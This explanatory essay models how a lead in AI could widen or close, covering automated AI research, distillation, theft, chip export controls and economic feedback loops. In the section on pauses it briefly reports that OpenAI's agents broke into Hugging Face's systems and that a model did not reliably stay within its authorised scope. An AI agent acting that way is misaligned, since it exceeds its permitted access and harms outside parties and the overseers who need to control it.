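Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that software improvement would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. After that, each doubling of software efficiency takes a different time from the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

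The exponent p is about 0.3 at the median values. It is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and extra researchers can't fully make up for a shortage of compute. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before. If r is 3.6, it takes 14% less, and if r is 0.4, 37% more.

At the median, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Software that had been doubling in efficiency every three months would begin doubling every 11 days. Progress would then accelerate gently and later slow, because r falls as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that those limits are 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away, and call this a massive uncertainty.

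They estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten would. They put the chances of fitting the same amounts into four months at 40% and 10%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The model keeps compute constant, which probably makes it too cautious, but it assumes that nobody pauses to check that the AI is safe.

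If two developers follow the same path four months apart, the gap between them at any moment is the progress the leader made in the last four months. The four-month estimates therefore imply a 40% chance that a four-month lead would at some point equal three years of progress at recent rates.

### Two developers four months apart

Suppose methods improve threefold a year, and the leader automates its research four months before the follower. When the leader automates, its methods are 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. Automation then makes the leader's research four times as fast, so over the next four months its methods improve about 4.3-fold, as much as they would have in 16 months at the old pace. By then the follower has reached the level at which the leader automated, and its research also speeds up fourfold.

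From then on, the leader's methods stay 4.3 times as efficient as the follower's. As with Kokotajlo's two cars on a motorway ramp, the gap has tripled but the leader is still four months ahead.

The time lead grows if the follower's automated research is slower than the leader's. Compute could easily cause this, since AI researchers run on chips and also need chips to test their ideas. In Davidson and Houlden's model, at their median values, the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.6. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute, which is about China's position relative to the United States, would work at 31% of the leader's pace. The table applies this to the example:

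| Follower's compute | Follower's pace after automation | Time lead when the follower automates | Time lead a year later | Leader's advantage in methods a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 4 times the old pace | 4 months | 4 months | 4.3 times |
| A third | 2.1 times | 8 months | 19 months | 36 times |
| A seventh | 1.2 times | 13 months | 39 months | 89 times |

A follower with twice the leader's compute would work at six times the old pace and overtake the leader about eight months after automating.

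These figures assume that each side makes all its own discoveries, that one project uses all of a country's chips, and that the two sides progressed equally fast before automation despite their different compute. Even so, they suggest that automation would widen the gap between rivals with unequal compute, such as the United States and China, more than the gap between two companies with similar numbers of chips.

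Davidson expects software improvements to run out. The gap in methods would then close, so a leader that wanted to dominate through better software would have to act before that happened.

### What could keep the gap small

A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent most of the speed-up. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems at 30 times human speed increases research labour 900-fold but makes software progress only 15 times as fast. Even this assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments, for instance by choosing better ones. If they can't, research would speed up very little. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

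*AI 2027* reports that AI researchers, when asked how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute, said about 40%. This suggests that compute is not a very tight constraint, but the researchers were guessing about conditions they probably hadn't worked under. If experiments turn out to be the main constraint, a leader would gain less from automating first and more from having more chips.

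Training a new model from scratch also takes months, so a leader four months ahead might have time for only one new model before its rival automated AI research too. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around both constraints. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each could get shorter as research advanced.

The time needed for each round of improvement still limits how extreme an explosion could be. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of AI took a month and was twice as good as the last, AI would improve about 4,000-fold in a year, which would be enormous but still only exponential growth.

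AI may also be good mainly at finding easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, participants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about $2,500 worth of work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions, whereas $10,000 worth of human work would have produced about a 4% improvement. The test was hard for the agents because people had already found the easy gains, but an AI leader's software would also be heavily optimised.

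If AI can improve only some parts of a system, progress may speed up and then stall, because the other parts become weak links, as can happen in an economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

The same paper considers an acceleration confined to *narrow* capabilities useful for improving algorithms. AI is more likely to advance quickly where a computer can check the results, as in programming and mathematics. A leader might then get far ahead in software while its lead in running factories or planning a war barely changed. For dominance, the breadth of the acceleration matters as much as its overall speed. A large lead in programming could be very useful for cyberattacks but much less useful for building missile defences.

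Leaks could close the gap quickly, because a follower that stole the leader's automated researcher would get both its accumulated improvements and its speed. Partial leaks also help followers. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used to answer. Forethought argues that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. If the leader sells access to its best model, followers may not have to steal anything, since their researchers can use it too.

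On the other hand, automation would increase the share of progress that the leader makes itself, and a low share undermined Kokotajlo's original argument about lead times. If the leader produced 30% of the world's research and then worked four times as fast while everyone else continued as before, its share would rise to 63%. The leader would get the full benefit only while it kept its discoveries secret and its rivals had not automated their own research.

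Rivals may automate AI research at so nearly the same time that no large gap can open. The best American companies are usually only weeks apart, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one combined index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. With a seven-week lead and a fourfold speed-up, the leader's methods would become only 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's, and a rival with twice the compute could more than make up for that.

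Companies are automating gradually, which delays the gap but doesn't prevent it if both follow the same path. If the follower is four months behind, the leader will be 16 months of old-pace progress ahead once it has worked at four times the old pace for four months, however slowly it reached that pace.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale developed by Epoch AI. It means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it was at the highest level, where AI works without human involvement.

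Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages between employees, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would allow a more independent check than grading by Anthropic's own model.

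The 26% is also a share of work, so it doesn't show how much faster research has become, because the tasks people still do can delay the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its later update, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how much help such a system still needs. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing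 code for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If research output rises with the square root of compute, losing 30% would reduce output by 16%, so agents worth that much compute would be raising output by about 20%. This estimate is a rough inference from a survey, but it is far below a fourfold speed-up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's activity figures do not independently establish faster scientific progress.

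These reports come from companies that choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Still, the two companies reported large increases within the same few months, which fits the view that close rivals would automate at nearly the same time.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

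*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the available figures to build a test of whether progress could accelerate without more human researchers or more training compute. A threefold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 7 points. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, as the paper assumes, those 7 points would have to raise research productivity about threefold, or roughly 15% per point, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

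Anthropic employees said in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The paper compares this with early 2025, when studies had not established any clear gain. The best Claude model's score rose by 16 index points over that period, so even a fourfold increase in productivity comes to only 9% per point, compounded.

The true figure is probably lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates, with low confidence, that AI makes Anthropic employees' work only about 1.55 times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that speedup is less than 3% per point.

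The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort were still only tripling, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 7% per point. The employees' estimate would then meet the threshold, but Redwood Research's would not. The calculation also averages over more than a year, during which AI went from helping occasionally to running much of the work, so the latest index points may have added more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

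In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Acceleration could also come from outside software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop, in which AI raises economic output, which pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. A follower six months behind would have several years to respond before the fastest stage, unless the leader cut it off from chips or markets.

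### A lead of months in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* shows how a short lead could become overwhelming if automation went much faster than this. In its median forecast, which Davidson and Houlden summarise, AI takes eight months to go from matching the best human programmers to far surpassing the best AI researchers, and five more months to surpass people in every kind of mental work. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these 13 months would bring as much progress as ten years at recent rates, and they put the chance of an even faster intelligence explosion at about 20%.

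At the end of that period, a follower six months behind would lack nearly five years of progress at the old rate, and a company seven weeks behind would lack a little over a year. In this scenario, a lead like the American one over China would become very large, while the leading American companies would stay much closer together.

The scenario's estimates of research speed imply an even wider gap. It forecasts that AI equal to the best programmers would make software progress 5 times as fast, and that AI equal to the best researchers would make it 417 times as fast. A leader with the second kind of AI would therefore progress about 80 times as fast as a follower with the first, which is close to Kokotajlo's guess of a hundredfold difference at a six-month lag. Davidson and Houlden think that overall AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now, and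 possibly more than 10 times. They don't think it could be 30 times as fast without a major change in how developers build AI.

The 13 months begin only when AI can match the best programmers across their work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours, so they had apparently not reached that point.

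## How do followers catch up, and what slows them?

A follower can catch up without reinventing what the leader has already invented. It can wait for costs to fall, read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's staff, train on the leader's models' answers or steal from the leader. Some of these methods take a day and others take years. Most can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it.

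### Falling costs

Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of such savings. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given capability. The *performance effect* is that every actor can do more with the same budget, so the biggest spender stays ahead even as capabilities spread.

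Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on training, a follower $100 million and an individual $10,000. A certain capability would cost $9 billion today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year.

| Actor | Budget | Years until it can afford the capability | Leader's budget at that point, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Follower | $100 million | 4.1 | 10 |
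| Individual | $10,000 | 12.5 | 100,000 |

The follower gets the capability 2.1 years after the leader, but by then the leader can afford something ten times as expensive. If neither budget changes, the delay and the gap stay the same. In practice, leaders have increased their spending quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the leader in this example doubled its budget every year for three years and the follower's stayed the same, the gap would grow to 80-fold and the delay to four years.

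When a capability is dangerous no matter what rivals have, the time followers take to acquire it matters more than how far ahead the leader is. A follower that learns to design a deadly pathogen in year four can do the same damage however far ahead the leader is by then, unless the leader has used the two-year delay to build defences. That may be hard, since Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxins designed with a somewhat weaker one.

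How long followers take to catch up matters more than the gap in performance where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no extra accuracy and everyone else catches up. The gap matters more in direct contests such as financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit. War includes both situations. A country can deter an attack with nuclear missiles worse than its enemy's, but its drones may be useless against slightly better ones.

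Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the two effects, not to fit data. Their basic model also assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. Whether that holds depends on how knowledge spreads.

### Papers, people and proof that something works

AI companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies.

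Followers can gain a leader's knowledge immediately by hiring its researchers, but the leader can hire from followers too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers have moved both ways between OpenAI and smaller companies such as Mistral. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers changing jobs may therefore help the leader more than China.

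A follower can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works, because it then knows which expensive approach is worth trying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with roughly a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

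Copying still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, about half of China's measured lag. Followers also have to find out which details matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying saved most of the experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax's spending fits this pattern and Zhipu's doesn't, but the comparison is inconclusive because it has data on only three companies.

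### Open weights

The fastest legal way for followers to catch up is to use model weights that the leader has published. They can run the model the same day, and the developer can't take it back. But the best American models are closed, so for now followers mainly get Chinese capabilities this way. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing, a third country or small company with the chips to run their models is therefore not much further behind the United States than China is.

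Developers of open models may not keep publishing them. Epoch AI describes how Meta's Mark Zuckerberg championed open models in 2024, before the company backed away from them. Alibaba has also shown signs of preferring closed releases, while Baidu moved toward open ones after DeepSeek's success. These decisions depend on business and government strategy, so the lag of open models could change abruptly even if the technology doesn't.

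### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over developers distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By the autumn it had accused seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. SCSP, an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such counts come from the providers and that nobody has independently verified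 them.

The volume of distilled data is large enough to matter. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage of training, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

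Experiments with R1 show how much of a model's ability survives. Researchers distilled it into smaller models and compared them on contest mathematics (AIME), an easier set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
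| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion model nearly matches its teacher on the easier mathematics but scores a third lower than the teacher on the science questions. A follower can therefore copy a narrow skill with a small model, but needs a large one to copy broad ability. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

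If a follower's compute and methods both triple every year, a threefold saving is worth six months. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, instead of six or seven. However, that help includes chips and other data.

Specialists disagree about whether distillation is essential. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and says it greatly shortens development. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The technical reason, according to Interconnects, is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, where a developer can't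 substitute another model's attempts for its own model's. The agencies may have evidence that outsiders lack. But distillation could be central to these companies' strategy and still not save them many months, if they would otherwise have used something nearly as good.

By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch index, the American lead over China fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. The American agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the lead grew while they were under way, though it might have grown more without them.

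People also disagree about whether a distilled model can surpass its teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true, and cites the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Interconnects adds that Anthropic's own mid-sized Claude model was once ahead of the larger one, probably in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well. A follower could use distillation to overtake the leader in a particular skill, but it would have to add something of its own.

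### Can a developer stop it?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic turned away significant revenue to achieve this, and its filters occasionally block legitimate requests. Anthropic also expects distillers to keep adapting indefinitely, and it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences.

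Followers can also switch to copying another developer's model when one restricts access. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a report, based on anonymous sources, that the two companies switched to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened access. The claim is unverified, but if it is true, one company's defences do little to slow a follower, because the best American models are usually only weeks apart. To slow China substantially, all the leading developers would have to protect their models equally well.

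### Theft

A follower that steals a model's weights skips both the research and the training run. Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try this. The thief catches up with the leader once it gets the model running, but falls behind again as the leader develops better models. A follower that stole the leader's best model once a year, and made no progress of its own, would be six months behind on average, about as far behind as China is now.

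Stealing methods is slower than stealing a model, because the thief still has to train one, but the benefit lasts longer, since the thief can use the methods in every later model. Stealing both would damage a leader most, because the thief could start improving the stolen model immediately, limited mainly by its chips.

### Chips that get around the controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have got around the controls by buying smuggled chips and renting chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres. American law allowed this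 because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

In November 2026 the American government tried to close this gap. Under a new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify who uses their chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Sellers also need extra licences to supply Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

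If China's compute and the efficiency of its methods each triple every year, it would make up a one-time loss of a quarter of its compute in about a month and a half. Slower growth would set it back more. If the controls made its compute double every year instead of tripling, then after three years it would have 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and would need about eight months to make up the difference.

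It is hard to tell how much the controls have lengthened the American lead, because nobody knows how fast China would have progressed without them. Anthropic points out that executives at top Chinese AI companies say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap may be widening. These executives know their own companies well, but they would benefit if Washington relaxed the controls.

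### Could the United States lock in a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 suggests that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States and its allies have stopped most smuggling, remote access and distillation and tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, and China will not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes remain open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for that gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, adequate systems abroad.

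The forecast assumes that China can't make enough good chips itself, that governments can enforce the controls, and that a large advantage in compute produces a long lead. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The lead this would produce depends on how fast China progresses:

| China's compute grows each year by | Methods improve each year by | Time lead from 11 times the compute |
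|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 times | 8 months |
| 3 times | 3 times | 13 months |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 19 months |

These rough figures, which use the same conversion from compute to months as before, make the lower end of Anthropic's range plausible. The lead would reach 24 months only if China's growth slowed even further or the leader's automated research widened the gap. The calculation leaves out anything China learns from American models, so it assumes that the campaign against distillation succeeds.

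Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies because they would weaken companies that compete with it on price. The paper's assumptions, especially about enforcement, should therefore be checked, though they could still be correct. The paper calls such a lead enormously advantageous but doesn't claim it would be decisive, and it describes the competition as a contest with no finish line.

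### Do controls help China in the long run?

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. According to JPMorganChase, American companies have also told Washington that restrictions reduce the revenue they need to stay at the frontier.

Anthropic replies that China's main programmes to build a chip industry began years before the controls and have not closed the gap. This timing shows that the controls didn't create China's ambition, but they could still have strengthened it. Anthropic also mentions an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

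Reports conflict about which chips DeepSeek uses. JPMorganChase says DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei's chips, which would suggest that Chinese substitutes are already good enough to train a strong model. But Anthropic, writing in the same month, cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about later years because China's chip industry will have had more time to catch up. If the most important AI systems arrive by 2029, export controls probably lengthen the American lead when it matters most. If they arrive in the late 2030s, the controls may by then have helped create a competitor that no longer needs American chips.

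A lead in models may also matter less than how many people and machines use them. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on having the most capable AI, and China as betting on spreading adequate AI through its factories, government and foreign markets. China's bet looks better for work that AI can improve only up to a point, since a factory gains little from a model more capable than its machines need. The American bet looks better for contests such as cyberattack and defence, where an adequate system can lose to a superior one.

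### Selling, hoarding and pausing

The leader also affects the gap by choosing who can use its best model. Selling access gives followers a model to distil and a tool for their own research. The leader could instead restrict the model to its own products or to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Interconnects doubts that any leading developer will stop selling general access soon, because customers expect it. Forethought says that if the American government banned sales abroad, customers there might switch to Chinese competitors.

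If distillation saved a follower two thirds of the compute it would otherwise need, and a leader could prevent this by ending sales, doing so would add six months to its lead under the earlier assumptions. But if the lost revenue forced the leader to give up two thirds of its own compute, it would lose the same six months. A company that depends on sales would therefore gain little, and almost nothing if followers could distil a rival's model instead. A government would do better if it could fund the compute from taxes and restrain all its companies at once.

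A leader can also give up some of its lead to work on safety. Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release products with less testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate, whereas a large lead gives democracies time to set rules. If the leader pauses for a month and the follower keeps going at the same speed, the lead shrinks by a month.

OpenAI provided the main test cases in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

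A two-week pause would use up more than a quarter of a seven-week lead over another American company, but only about 7% of a lead of six and a half months over China. Two weeks of progress is about half a point on the Epoch index, which is too little for the index to detect. A company that shelves a release loses revenue and its place in public rankings, but it keeps what it has learned, and others can't distill the model.

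American rivals may have gained on OpenAI, since Google and then Anthropic led one combined index in November. But the leader often changes anyway, and Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training over the summer. There is no clear sign that China gained. In December it was still an estimated six to seven months behind, close to its average lag before the pauses.

A much longer American pause would let China catch up, though perhaps not at full speed. Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already on sale, but the closer they came to those models, the less would be left to copy. Epoch AI notes that a follower can pass the frontier only with its own new methods and data, and would probably find these more slowly than companies with far more compute. A pause that used up the whole lead would not remove that obstacle unless China also had enough chips to do the research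 itself.

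## When does an early economic lead keep growing?

A leader can spend its income from AI on more chips and improve its AI by using it widely. If these gains outpace the follower's efforts to catch up, the lead keeps growing. In a report RAND published in February 2026, Sytsma calls this a *decisive economic advantage*. Feedback within the economy widens an initial lead until, barring a large outside shock, no realistic policy would let the follower restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma uses equations and simulations, rather than observations, to work out when this would happen.

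Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a decisive economic advantage doesn't include the ability to coerce anyone. Sytsma notes that the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power. The advantage may also be temporary, because the conditions that produce it can change.

### The model

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does), hardware (the chips, data centres and energy to run it) and other capital. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

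Three equations give the yearly change in the technology gap (Δx), the deployment gap (Δz) and the hardware gap (Δh):

change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if any)

change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

In words:

- The technology gap grows with the leader's head start (φ) and with what the leader learns from using its AI (β). Only AI that has hardware to run on produces this learning.
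- The deployment gap grows with the head start (ξ) and because people use better AI more (ρ). A shortage of hardware holds it back (τ).
- The hardware gap grows with the head start (ψ) and with the leader's extra income (μ), where Δy is the income gap.

The three λs describe how each gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it.

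The pace of investment determines how soon better technology and wider deployment raise income. Suppose they make the leader's workforce, human and artificial, twice as productive as the follower's. If investors respond at once, the leader's income is also twice the follower's. If investors respond slowly, the leader's income is only 1.6 times the follower's at first, and closing half of the gap between 1.6 and 2 takes 8 to 14 years. Slow investment therefore delays divergence but can't prevent it when hardware is ample.

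### Two thresholds

If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's further progress enough to outweigh all catching up, so the gap grows whatever the other values are. Sytsma treats this case as an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, the gap can still grow in two ways.

When hardware is ample, it grows if

βρ > λxλz

This is the *deployment flywheel*, in which using AI improves it and better AI gets used more. The left side measures how strong that loop is. The right side, a product of two negative numbers, measures how strongly the follower catches up in technology and deployment.

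When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI until it has more chips, so the loop has to run through investment. The gap grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The leader spends its income on hardware, runs more AI on it, uses what it learns to improve the AI, and earns more income as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes similar loops, in which output pays for compute and growth generates data. It adds that "output" can also mean a single company's revenue, so reinvestment might widen gaps between companies too.

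Two of the report's illustrative cases show why hardware matters. Sytsma calls them "stable gap" and "development flywheel":

| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.15 each | −0.2 each |
| β (learning from use) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ (better AI gets used more) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ (income into hardware) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| With ample hardware | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the gap grows | 0.81 > 0.04, so the gap grows |
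| With scarce hardware | 0.01 < 0.015, so the gap shrinks | 0.09 > 0.02, so the gap grows |

In the "stable" case, the gap would double about every five years if hardware were ample. But the leader's deployment would soon outgrow its hardware, and the gap would then halve about every 32 years, which is slow enough to look stable over two decades. In the flywheel case, scarce hardware only slows the growth, so the gap doubles every four or five years instead of every year. Catch-up is faster in this case than in the stable one, but the leader learns so much from each deployment that the gap still grows.

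### Is there a minimum lead?

The thresholds don't depend on the size of the lead. Any lead grows if the feedback is strong enough and shrinks if it is too weak, so in this model economic dominance doesn't require a particular margin.

The size of the lead still affects how long dominance takes. Since the gap is a logarithm, doubling it squares the ratio of the two incomes. Here is how two leads would grow if the gap doubled every five years:

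| Leader's income at the start, relative to the follower's | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times | 26 times | 657 times |

A very small lead would be less secure in practice than in the model, which leaves out chance. If the leader were 1% ahead, a single breakthrough could put the follower in front, and the same feedback would then work in the follower's favour.

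### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter's value at random from a range. Every value in the range was equally likely, and the draws were independent.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx (technology) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete, and estimates of how much automation would speed up research |
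| λz (deployment) | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh (hardware) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ (income into hardware) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| β and ρ (learning and use) | 0 to 1 | No empirical precedent |
| τ (effect of a hardware shortage) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No empirical precedent |

The leader also got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. This isn't a time lead in the usual sense. It is the period during which outside advantages, such as better research institutions, push the leader ahead, after which they fade. There were 500 runs for each combination of head start and speed of investment:

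| Head start | Investment | Runs in which the gap shrinks | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 58% |

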